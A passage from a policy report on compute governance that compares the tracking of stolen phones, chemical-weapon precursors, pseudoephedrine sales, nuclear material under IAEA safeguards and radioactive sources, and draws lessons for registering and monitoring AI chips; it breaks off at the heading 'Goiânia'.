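Google's objection was more about organization. Wingrove said that Google identifies its customers by their accounts, while operators built the IMEI blacklist for their own use, so the whole industry would have to agree on a new use for it. Martin Wrigley, an MP who had written a stolen-phone system for the operator Orange some 30 years earlier, answered that Google could use both methods, and Wingrove did not say this was impossible.

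Davis also argued that concentrating on IMEIs would neglect the trade in parts. That is a reason to take other measures as well as blocking phones. Katarina Zotovic, a digital forensics analyst, raised a harder problem. She doubted that a block on online services would greatly reduce theft, since people can install some apps without those services. She also feared that if a block removed only part of a phone's value, gangs might steal more phones to keep up their income.

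Some MPs suspected a financial motive. Kit Malthouse, a former policing minister, pointed out that victims and insurers spend about £50 million a year replacing phones stolen in London, and that makers also earn money from services on stolen phones abroad. Davis denied that Apple benefits. The £50 million is tiny compared with the $31 billion Apple spends on research each year, though worldwide spending on replacements would be far larger.

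The government initially left the matter to the police and the companies. In *Mobile Phones*, a written answer to Parliament, the policing minister said that the Home Office was supporting their talks (Jones, 2026). A week later the head of the Metropolitan Police, Mark Rowley, gave the industry until June to make stolen phones unusable anywhere in the world and said he would otherwise ask for a law. In June he announced Apple's stronger lock and the data-sharing agreement, but not an automatic block on every phone the police report stolen.

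He asked for legislation anyway. The police want minimum technical standards and want all phone companies to publish how many stolen phones reconnect. By July ministers were considering mandatory standards in case voluntary measures fell short, according to a summary of a letter from the minister Liz Kendall in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Secretary of State* (2026). Kendall wrote that the "ultimate test" was whether thefts kept falling. The reconnection figures would be a better test of the locks, because extra patrols in Westminster can reduce theft without making a stolen phone harder to reactivate in Algeria.

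## Declaring chemicals and logging purchases of drug precursors

Liquid chemicals can't be tracked by serial number like phones, cigarette packs and medicine boxes, because nobody can tell two deliveries apart once a factory mixes them. Governments therefore monitor quantities and buyers. Factories declare how much of a dangerous chemical they make, and pharmacies record who buys a cold medicine that criminals can turn into methamphetamine. Both regimes rely on thresholds, which set how much a factory can make before it must report and how much a customer can buy. Illegal drug makers have spent decades getting around such thresholds, so there is good evidence of how they fail.

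### The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains chemical weapons and weapon ingredients that have modest commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The treaty also covers factories that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of these factories could switch to making weapons.

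| Chemicals | A plant must declare above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams, for medical and research laboratories | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some types | 200 tonnes |

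The thresholds rise because the chemicals become more common. A few kilograms of a nerve agent would be alarming, while a chemical company may handle thousands of tonnes of phosgene. Plants declare only the Schedule 3 chemicals they produce, so a factory that buys one and uses it up does not declare it.

Companies report to their own government, which sends the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspecting body. Governments must do this every year, as OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) restates. They must also send forecasts for the coming year, at least 90 days before it begins for Schedule 1 chemicals and at least 60 days before for Schedules 2 and 3, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

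About 5,000 plants are open to inspection, in more than 80 countries by Diplomat Magazine's count. The OPCW inspected 241 a year before the pandemic, according to India's statement *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), which urges a return to that number. The OPCW planned only 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. Its budget decision, OPCW (2025), provides for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027.

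At 210 inspections a year, the average plant would get one about every 24 years, compared with about every 15 years for an American gun dealer. Plants that make only unscheduled chemicals are the great majority of the 5,000, but they were due only 130 of the 200 inspections planned for each of 2024 and 2025, or roughly one per plant every 30 years.

The OPCW's 2026 budget is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification. That is €158,000 per industry inspection, but the true cost must be lower because the verification money also pays for other work, such as inspections related to chemical weapons themselves.

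Closer checks on bulk chemicals would cost much more and could still miss a diversion. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes a year and its meters are accurate to 1 percent. Even after going through every record, an inspector would have to accept an unexplained gap of 100 tonnes, enough to make a large amount of poison gas. Nuclear inspectors measure stocks and balance the accounts, but they deal with much smaller amounts. Chips are easier to account for than chemicals or nuclear material because an inspector can count them exactly.

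### Cold medicine behind the counter

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant and the main ingredient in the methamphetamine made in small American labs. In 2004 police reported more than 24,000 "lab incidents", a count that includes working labs, dump sites and seized equipment. Oklahoma restricted pseudoephedrine sales that year, and more than 30 other states followed by November 2005.

Congress then passed the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect in stages during 2006. *Drug Control* (2013), by the federal audit office GAO, describes its rules. A customer could buy at most 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams a month. Boxes sold in 2011 held about 2 grams on average, so the monthly limit came to four or five boxes. Shops had to keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Customers had to show identification and sign a logbook with their name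 and address, and the seller checked that the name matched the identification.

A paper logbook shows only what one shop sold, so a customer could buy a full allowance at each of several shops. Many states therefore linked the logs electronically. By December 2012, 19 states had systems that checked each purchase against a shared database and blocked the sale if the buyer had reached the limit. Seventeen of them used the National Precursor Log Exchange, which the makers of the medicine pay for. The makers had a commercial reason to prefer electronic tracking to the main alternative, a prescription requirement, which would have reduced their sales much more.

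In 2011 the exchange covered 11 states, recorded 15.5 million purchases and refused another 435,000, or 2.7 percent of all attempts. Nobody knows how many of the refused customers were buying for illegal drug makers and how many wanted the medicine for themselves or their families.

Police found the linked logs useful. A task force in Tennessee put a watch on a suspect, received an email when the suspect bought pseudoephedrine, and found that the suspect had sold it to a methamphetamine maker in Mississippi. But officers in Tennessee and Indiana also missed their older systems, which let a sale over the limit go through and then reported it. The sale gave them evidence of an offense and grounds for a search warrant. A system that refuses the sale prevents the offense, but the police don't learn who the buyer is. Officials who track chips would also have to choose between stopping a suspicious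 order and following it.

### The supply shock of 1995

The most dramatic success came in mid-1995, a decade before the logbooks, when the federal government shut down a supplier of methamphetamine ingredients. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured what happened before and after the shutdown.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
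| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among arrestees also fell, by 55 percent, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially. Dobkin and Nicosia, as quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, attribute the success to a "highly concentrated input supply market" and warn that it may be hard to repeat elsewhere.

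In a before-and-after study, what looks like the effect of a policy may have another cause. That is less of a concern here because the fall was so large and sudden, and because hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not fall with it. It is harder to tell which policy caused the fall, since a federal law that tightened controls on ingredients took effect in August 1995.

*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of controls on precursors, the chemicals drugs are made from, and sorted 37 interventions by whether they worked.

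| Target | Interventions | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| A company diverting chemicals | 2 | 2 |

The pattern supports acting where there are few suppliers, though the numbers are small. The review also probably counts one event twice. It lists the 1995 law and the 1995 closure as separate successes, but the underlying studies credit each with the same effects, roughly halving hospital admissions in California and cutting purity by about 70 percentage points.

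Much of the other evidence comes from a single team led by James Cunningham. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni 2024) examines twelve of the team's studies and finds that similar rules seemed to have very different effects, and that the team neglected other explanations for sudden changes. The team's most striking result is that after a 2006 American rule on a chemical used to make cocaine, cocaine prices doubled and use fell by about a third, with little recovery for years. Giommoni and his colleagues propose checking whether prices also jumped in other countries. This is a good test because every country gets its cocaine from South America, so a rule that disrupted production there should have raised prices everywhere.

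### Fewer labs, but no less methamphetamine

Lab incidents fell roughly 70 percent, from over 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007. The logbook laws cannot have caused all of this drop, because it began before most of them took effect.

*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) separates the effect of state precursor laws from the national fall in drug labs by using the fact that 35 states passed their laws at different times. It compares each state's change with the change in the rest of the country that month, and allows each state its own underlying trend. It estimates that the laws reduced the number of labs by 36 percent, about half the national fall.

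The study counts only the labs that police found. Some officers used the logbooks to decide which homes to visit, so the laws may have made each lab easier to find. If the number of labs fell by half while the chance of finding each one rose by a tenth, police would record a fall of only 45 percent. The laws may therefore have reduced the number of labs by somewhat more than 36 percent. Chip inspectors would have the same problem, because better tracking can raise the number of known diversions even as smuggling declines.

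Methamphetamine remained as available as before. Dobkin and his colleagues found no rise in its price and no fall in positive drug tests among employees or hospital patients. Small labs produced about 35 percent of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. Even if the laws cut that output by a quarter, in line with the study's estimate for labs of all sizes, they removed only about 9 percent of the supply, which importers could replace.

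Closing labs was still worthwhile, because labs catch fire and poison the people who live in them. Police reported that labs affected more than 21,000 children from 2002 to 2011. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) spent over $142 million cleaning up lab sites in roughly the same period.

### Electronic logs compared with prescriptions

The number of labs then rose again. GAO compared states that relied on linked electronic logs with two that required a prescription. Oklahoma and Tennessee began using electronic logs in 2006, and Kentucky began in 2008.

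| Year | Whole country | Kentucky | Oklahoma | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Over 24,000 | 622 | 914 | 2,369 |
| 2007 | About 7,000 | 310 | 114 | 603 |
| 2010 | Over 15,000 | 1,359 | 880 | 2,153 |

Incidents roughly doubled nationwide between 2007 and 2010, but they at least tripled in each of these states. The logs probably did not make matters worse, since labs were spreading fastest in that part of the country, but they did not stop the increase. Officials blamed organized buying and a simpler production method that needed less pseudoephedrine.

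States that required a prescription did better, though how much better is uncertain. Mississippi began requiring one in July 2010, and by 2011 its lab incidents had fallen 66 percent from their peak. But three of its four neighbors recorded falls of 54 to 57 percent between 2009 and 2011. Some of these declines may reflect a drop in reporting, because police had an incentive to report labs when the DEA paid for the cleanup, and that money ran out for much of 2011.

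Oregon's incidents had fallen by nearly 63 percent before its prescription rule began in 2006. Using a statistical model, GAO attributed a further fall of more than 90 percent to the rule, but Cunningham's team found no effect, perhaps because so few labs were left. The most convincing comparison is within Missouri. In the southeast, where most of the communities with local prescription rules are, incidents fell by nearly half from 2010 to 2011, while they rose by almost 7 percent statewide. The shortage of cleanup money affected the whole state, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

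Prescription requirements were also much harder on honest customers. Recorded sales in Mississippi fell from about 749,000 packages in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Some of the missing buyers were supplying labs, but others must have been people with colds who gave up or bought something else. GAO could not estimate the burden on them. People with Mississippi identification also made more than 172,000 purchases in neighboring states. Despite the drop in sales, the price of methamphetamine in Mississippi did not change, according to a study in Giommoni and colleagues' review.

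### Splitting purchases among many buyers

The linked logs failed mainly because they checked purchases by name, and a drug maker could get around them by recruiting more buyers. In this practice, which police call smurfing, each recruit buys no more than the legal amount and an organizer collects the boxes. A box that cost $7 or less in a shop could resell for $30 to $100. One ring of at least eight people in Tennessee used more than 70 false identities over nine months, and the electronic system blocked only one of its purchases.

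A limit on how many chips each company may buy would invite the same response. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration withdrew that May, would have let many foreign buyers each import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. That allowance was worth $17 million to $68 million at 2023 prices, so a smuggler could easily afford to set up a shell company to claim each one. But officials would have far fewer buyers to examine than those who monitor a pharmacy database with 15 million purchases a year, and could ask each buyer to show them a data center.

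### Moving production abroad

Controls in one country raise costs there and leave producers elsewhere unaffected. Freylejer and Orr (2023), as reported by Giommoni and colleagues, estimated that state limits on pseudoephedrine raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 percent. The market share of imports from Mexico then grew from around 60 percent to 75–85 percent near the border, and from 40 percent to 60–75 percent in the areas farthest from it. These imports offset 62 to 83 percent of the price rise that the controls would otherwise have caused.

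Freylejer and Orr found that prices rose by 30 to 55 percent, whereas Dobkin and his colleagues found no increase. Both studies found that imports offset most of the shock. After the Czech Republic tightened its rules in 2009, traffickers similarly turned to neighboring countries for their ingredients.

Chip production is much harder to move than the production of drug precursors. Methamphetamine makers recovered within months of losing a major supplier in 1995, but a rival to TSMC would take many years to build. Chinese buyers can more easily rent computing power abroad than build such a rival.

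### Switching to unlisted inputs

When a government lists controlled chemicals, drug producers learn which ones to avoid. The 1988 American law on precursors covered pseudoephedrine powder but not tablets, and later laws covered tablets but exempted blister packs. Dobkin and his colleagues describe how methamphetamine makers switched each time to a form that was still unregulated. Mexico began restricting the ingredients themselves in 2005. In *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues examined whether producers changed their recipe. American seizures of the most potent form of the drug fell by 62 percent after the first controls, which suggests that many producers did, and that quality fell somewhat.

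Chemists now make "designer precursors", new chemicals that fall outside the control lists and often have no legitimate use. In March 2024 the United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs responded by putting 18 precursors under international control at once, including whole families of related chemicals that producers might have turned to next. The six substances it added in March 2025 were finished drugs rather than precursors.

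Trade patterns suggest that suppliers are still adapting. *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), by NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, found that the total volume of precursor shipments to Mexico has been broadly stable since 2020, but the routes, companies and types of chemicals have changed dramatically. The trade still has choke points. NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026) found that a relatively small group of suppliers matters most and that one Mexican port, Manzanillo, dominates the imports.

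The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of this problem because it bans any toxic chemical made or kept for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. The schedules determine only what plants must declare. Chip rules that rely on a performance threshold have the same weakness as a list of chemicals, and Nvidia has lawfully designed chips for China that fell just below American limits. A ban on a particular use is harder to design around, but officials then have to prove what the buyer intended.

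Nobody has good evidence on whether the newest drug controls work. The review found no suitable study of fentanyl or other synthetic opioids, and the latest rule it covers dates from 2010. Researchers no longer have access to the DEA data on drug prices and purity that Dobkin and his colleagues used (Midgette and Reuter 2024).

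## Accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments use their civilian nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its inspectors check the average site more than twice a year, while the average chemical plant is inspected about once every 24 years. IAEA inspectors have a good chance of noticing if a few sealed cans of plutonium disappear. But at a large plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder, measurement errors could hide the loss of enough material for several bombs. The IAEA also depends on governments to declare what they have and to let inspectors in. Iraq hid a weapons program from the agency in the 1980s, and Iran has kept inspectors away from its most sensitive material since June 2025.

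### Declarations, measurements and seals

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, at first covered only particular projects. An early IAEA document, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), concerns assistance that the agency provided or supervised, which was not to be used for any military purpose. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Separate rules cover most radioactive sources in hospitals and factories.

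A government first declares its nuclear material and the design of each facility. Each facility's operator then measures and records what arrives, what leaves and what remains. The national authority turns these records into reports for the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with the facility's records, count the containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They also check the building against its declared design, because an extra pipe could be used to remove material.

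Inspectors can't always be present, so they use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. After measuring a container, they close it with a numbered seal that nobody should be able to open without leaving a trace. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement is still valid. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors may have to measure everything again. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* includes maintaining continuity of knowledge among the capabilities for which the agency seeks outside support. Seals could work the same way for AI chips. An inspector who found a server's seal intact would not need to open the server and count the chips.

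Countries with little or no nuclear material can sign a simpler agreement called a small quantities protocol. The IAEA decided in 2005 that the original version was a weakness in the system, but it reported that 15 countries still used it in 2024. American medicine regulators likewise gave small pharmacies more time, but the IAEA at least says openly that it no longer draws conclusions about the countries using the original version.

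### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA measures its task in significant quantities, each roughly the amount of material from which a government might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For uranium, the count covers only uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear explosion. It makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. The agency also sets timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors need to check each material.

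| Material | One significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The goals are shortest for material that a government could turn into a weapon fastest. The goal for spent fuel is three months because someone would first have to extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive rods.

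Some critics think the threshold quantities are too large. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and designs have improved since 1945. But lowering the thresholds would not improve the instruments, which at the largest plants are already far from precise enough to meet the current ones.

### The balance at a plutonium plant

For material that flows through pipes and tanks, inspectors rely on an equation:

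Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and measures 370 kg at the end. The material unaccounted for is 300 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 370 = 30 kg, or almost four significant quantities.

That figure alone does not show that anyone took plutonium. If the plant measures the 8 tonnes passing through it with an error of 1 percent, the balance has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if no one took any plutonium, the balance would often be off by 30 kg, and in some years the plant would appear to have gained plutonium.

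Inspectors therefore need a threshold for raising an alarm. To limit false alarms to one year in 20 at a plant with no missing plutonium, they have to set the threshold at about 1.645 times the uncertainty, or 132 kg. The chance of an alarm then depends on how much plutonium is missing, assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution.

| Plutonium actually missing | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
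| None | 5% |
| 8 kg (one significant quantity) | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

Taking enough material for one bomb would raise the chance of an alarm by only about one percentage point. The loss would have to reach 33 significant quantities for inspectors to be 95 percent sure of an alarm.

Balancing the books more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect. In a month the same plant handles about 667 kg, so the error is only 6.7 kg and the alarm threshold is 11 kg. A thief who took 8 kg in one month would have about a one-in-three chance of setting off the alarm. A patient thief could take the same 8 kg over a year, at two-thirds of a kilogram a month. Adding the months together reveals slow thefts only if the errors are random, because random errors partly cancel out and would total about 23 kg over the year. If an instrument always reads 1 percent too low, the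 errors add up to 80 kg over the year.

In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had built up in the equipment of a fuel factory at Tokai, Japan. The operator maintained that the plutonium was powder stuck inside the sealed boxes where staff handled it. Instruments could measure it there only roughly, so for years inspectors could not confirm the operator's account precisely. The operator eventually shut the plant and took equipment apart to recover the plutonium, at a cost of about $100 million. By late 1996, less than 10 kg remained unrecovered.

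A larger gap appeared at the reprocessing plant in the same town, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed a shortfall of 206 kg since 1977, about 3 percent of the 6,890 kg that should have been there. Officials later attributed most of it to waste, radioactive decay and errors in the original estimates of the fuel's plutonium content, which left 59 kg unexplained, more than seven significant quantities. The IAEA did not accuse Japan of diverting any of it. The smaller gap of 70 kg took more than two years to resolve, while the agency aims to detect a loss of 8 kg within a month.

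### How many cans to check

Counting sealed items is much easier. Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. A thief would need to take four cans to get one significant quantity, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing the theft without checking all 100.

If they check n cans at random out of N, each missing can has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the check. The chance that all D missing cans escape is about (1 − n/N)^D. Inspectors decide what risk of failure they can accept, call it β, and solve for the number of cans:

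n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))

With N = 100, D = 4 and β = 5 percent, inspectors would have to check 53 cans. An exact calculation gives a 95.5 percent chance of finding at least one of the four missing cans, so the approximation is slightly conservative. If each can held only half a kilogram, a thief would need 16 cans, and inspectors would have to check only 18. If a single can held 8 kilograms, inspectors would have to check 95.

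The formula assumes that nobody can predict which cans the inspectors will pick, and that inspectors will notice if a can is empty or holds something else. But a thief could take 80 grams, or 4 percent, from each of the 100 cans, which would yield 8 kg and leave every can in place. Inspectors therefore also have to measure some cans precisely. This kind of theft wouldn't work with AI chips, because a thief can't remove a small part of each chip.

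### What the IAEA spends

The IAEA budgeted €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, or 39 percent of its regular operating budget, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Nuclear Engineering International reported that IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023.

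These figures come to about 11 days and €132,000 per location per year. Individual sites vary widely, since a plutonium plant needs far more attention than a small research reactor. The average of €57,000 per inspection overstates the cost of an inspection itself, because the money also pays for laboratories and analysts. The figures exclude voluntary contributions and plant operators' spending on their own measurements and records.

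Governments have held the IAEA's budget flat while the amount of material under safeguards grows. The agency had asked for enough to keep up with inflation, and its members refused. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, the European Union's response to the 2027 budget, called the result a cut in real terms that the agency could not sustain without harming its work. Some members also pay late. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025. An AI chip regime that depended on yearly contributions from governments would face the same pressure, whereas revenue from a fee on each chip would grow with sales.

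### Iraq and the search for undeclared sites

Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited the nuclear center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. They found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in secret, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors uncovered the scale of the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much broader powers.

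Iraq also planned to use the fuel it had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from that fuel for a single bomb. Inspectors found all of the fuel in place in November. Iraq was still preparing for the extraction when American-led bombing stopped the work in January 1991. The next routine inspection would probably have come months later, so Iraq could have hoped to extract the uranium before anyone noticed.

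The IAEA tightened its rules in response. Governments used to submit the design of a new plant about 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. A revised rule, modified Code 3.1, requires them to do so as soon as they decide to build. In 1997 the agency also introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which governments declare related activities, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. The protocol also lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and test dust wiped from surfaces there for traces of nuclear material.

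The new methods can also reveal nuclear work that a country hid years earlier. The IAEA reported that in 2019 and 2020 its inspectors visited three places in Iran that the country had never declared as nuclear sites, and found man-made uranium particles at each. Israel had helped inspectors choose where to look by publicly naming one of the sites, Turquzabad, in 2018. The agency linked the sites to a program that ended in the early 2000s, more than 15 years before inspectors found the evidence.

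Unless a country has an Additional Protocol, the IAEA normally concludes only that its declared nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The protocol allows the agency to reach that conclusion about all of the country's nuclear material. It reached this broader conclusion for 75 countries in 2025 and was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). AI chips that smugglers have already taken to China are like undeclared material. A registry started now would cover new sales but miss those chips, even if all its entries were accurate.

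### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began. It estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent typical of weapons. At 60 percent, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 440.9 kg, so the accounts were in good order until the attacks.

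According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the bombed sites by November 2025. Iran had allowed some inspections at undamaged sites, including the Bushehr nuclear power plant and facilities in Tehran, but that month it ended an agreement on procedures for resuming inspections. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and inspectors have since been able to visit only Bushehr.

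The IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, lists 22 declared nuclear facilities in Iran. Seven of the ones hit in 2025 had contained nuclear material. The agency could not determine the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stock. In February it had seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. The traffic was a good reason to ask for a visit, but it did not show that anyone had moved the uranium.

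The IAEA's report of November 13, 2026, showed no improvement. By then inspectors had gone 17 months without checking material that they should normally verify every month. The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about a separate enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. Inspectors still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Iran had stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in 2021. Under that rule, the IAEA should have received the design when Iran decided to build the plant.

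Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible while the United States threatens further attacks. It has also demanded that the IAEA keep information about its program confidential, as the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*. The worry is understandable, because an accurate list of uranium locations would also help someone planning to bomb them. The IAEA replies that Iran's obligations remain in force and has suggested resuming inspections gradually. A registry of AI chips would raise a milder version of this problem, since it would show rivals and thieves where the most valuable data centers are.

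The IAEA has also lost count of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because inspectors have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make them. Centrifuges resemble AI chips more closely than uranium does, because they are countable machines that a government could install in an unmarked building. Ordinary safeguards deal mainly with material and never included counting centrifuges. Iran had allowed this under a separate deal, but withdrew access when it stopped honoring its commitments.

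### Whether safeguards detect or deter

The standard safeguards agreement aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material in good time, and to deter governments from attempting it through the risk of early detection. People disagree about which aim the system serves in practice.

The Nuclear Control Institute, an American group that campaigned against the civilian use of plutonium, publicized the 70 kg discrepancy at Tokai. It argued that safeguards can't give timely warning at such plants, so governments should not separate plutonium there. The figures for large plants support the claim about timely warning. If a theft raises the alarm rate only from 5 to 6 percent, the alarm gives almost no warning and would do little to deter a determined government.

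Defenders of safeguards reply that nobody relies on the balance alone. A thief would also have to get past cameras, seals, radiation detectors and inspectors who know the plant's design. A government can't be sure which of these will catch it, and even a modest risk of being caught may deter it when the penalty could be sanctions or war. This is plausible, but it means that deterrence at a large plant comes mostly from the cameras and visits, whose chance of catching a thief is much harder to calculate than the error in a balance.

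The historical record is encouraging but inconclusive. No government is publicly known to have taken a bomb's worth of declared material while inspectors had full access to it. According to Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, yet only ten have ever acquired them. But most governments may never have wanted a bomb, and alliances, export controls and the treaty discouraged others, so nobody can say how much accounting contributed.

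Iraq's choices offer some evidence that inspections deterred it from diverting its declared fuel. It spent years and a great deal of money on secret enrichment, and turned to the declared fuel only when it was in a hurry and already expected a war. Inspections at declared sites seem to have pushed the work to undeclared ones, much as limits on cold medicine pushed methamphetamine production to Mexico.

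That gives the IAEA a reason to spend less time re-counting material in countries it trusts and more time looking for hidden sites. It has moved this way since the 1990s by planning inspections around each country as a whole, a change the EU supports. Russia has objected that judgments about which countries to trust could become political, particularly if they draw on intelligence from rival governments. Counting every country's material by the same rules is fairer and easier to defend, but inspectors following those rules in Iraq focused on the declared fuel rather than the buildings nearby.

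## Registering radioactive sources until they are disposed of

Nuclear safeguards don't cover most of the radioactive material in hospitals and factories because nobody could make a nuclear bomb from it, but it can still kill people. Hospitals use it to treat cancer, engineers use it to find cracks in welds, and oil companies use it to study the rock around a well. The material is usually in a sealed source, a metal capsule often small enough to hold in one hand. Some capsules stay dangerous for more than a century, so governments have to know where they are long after their owners stop using them.

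### Five categories of danger

The IAEA ranks sources by how soon they would injure someone who handled them without protection. The ranking depends on a source's activity, or how many of its atoms decay each second. One terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion decays a second. The table combines the definitions in GAO's *High-Risk Radioactive Material* (2023) with the thresholds for caesium-137, a common material in medical machines.

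| Category | Effect of handling the source | Caesium-137 threshold | In the US tracking system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permanent injury likely after a few minutes | 100 TBq | Yes |
| 2 | Permanent injury possible in minutes to hours | 1 TBq | Yes |
| 3 | Permanent injury possible in some hours | 0.1 TBq | No |
| 4 and 5 | Permanent injury unlikely | Below 0.1 TBq | No |

Terrorists could also put a source in a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. GAO argues that even a Category 3 source could cause billions of dollars of damage this way, and it has urged the government since 2016 to track that category. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates sources together with most of the states, has refused. Tracking Category 3 could roughly double the number of sources in the system, judging by Canada's registry, which held 99,448 Category 3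 sources in 2025, compared with 95,239 in Categories 1 and 2, according to the country's nuclear regulator, CNSC.

### The American tracking system

The United States already licensed everyone who held a dangerous source, but a license usually sets only the maximum amount of material a holder may have. It does not list individual sources, as NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the National Source Tracking System* explains. Congress therefore ordered a national registry in 2005.

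Anyone who makes, transfers, receives, takes apart or disposes of a Category 1 or 2 source must now report the transaction by the end of the next business day. *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, lists what each report must contain. A manufacturer must give the source's model, serial number, material, activity and date of manufacture. The sender and the recipient both report a transfer, so officials can notice if a source leaves one company and never reaches the other. A disposal report must include the method, the date and the container's identity. Every January, holders must compare the sources they have with the database and correct any differences.

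By October 2024, about 1,400 license holders had more than 77,000 of these sources, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Protection and Security of Radiation Sources*. Only 977 license holders file reports in a typical year, spending a total of 2,181 hours, according to NRC's *Information Collection* (2025). The NRC values that time at about $0.69 million and puts its own costs at $3.4 million, for a total of about $53 per source per year, not counting the January check. Much of the government's cost is for running the database, so the cost per item should be lower in a larger system.

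The NRC also gave holders 97 optional data fields, such as shipping numbers, but no holder has ever used one. A chip registry that relied on voluntary entries could easily stay empty too.

The system is better at recording who has a source than where it is. Holders do not have to report moves between sites on the same license, or most trips to temporary worksites. A company that inspects welds may therefore drive a source around a state for months without updating the database.

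### Goiânia

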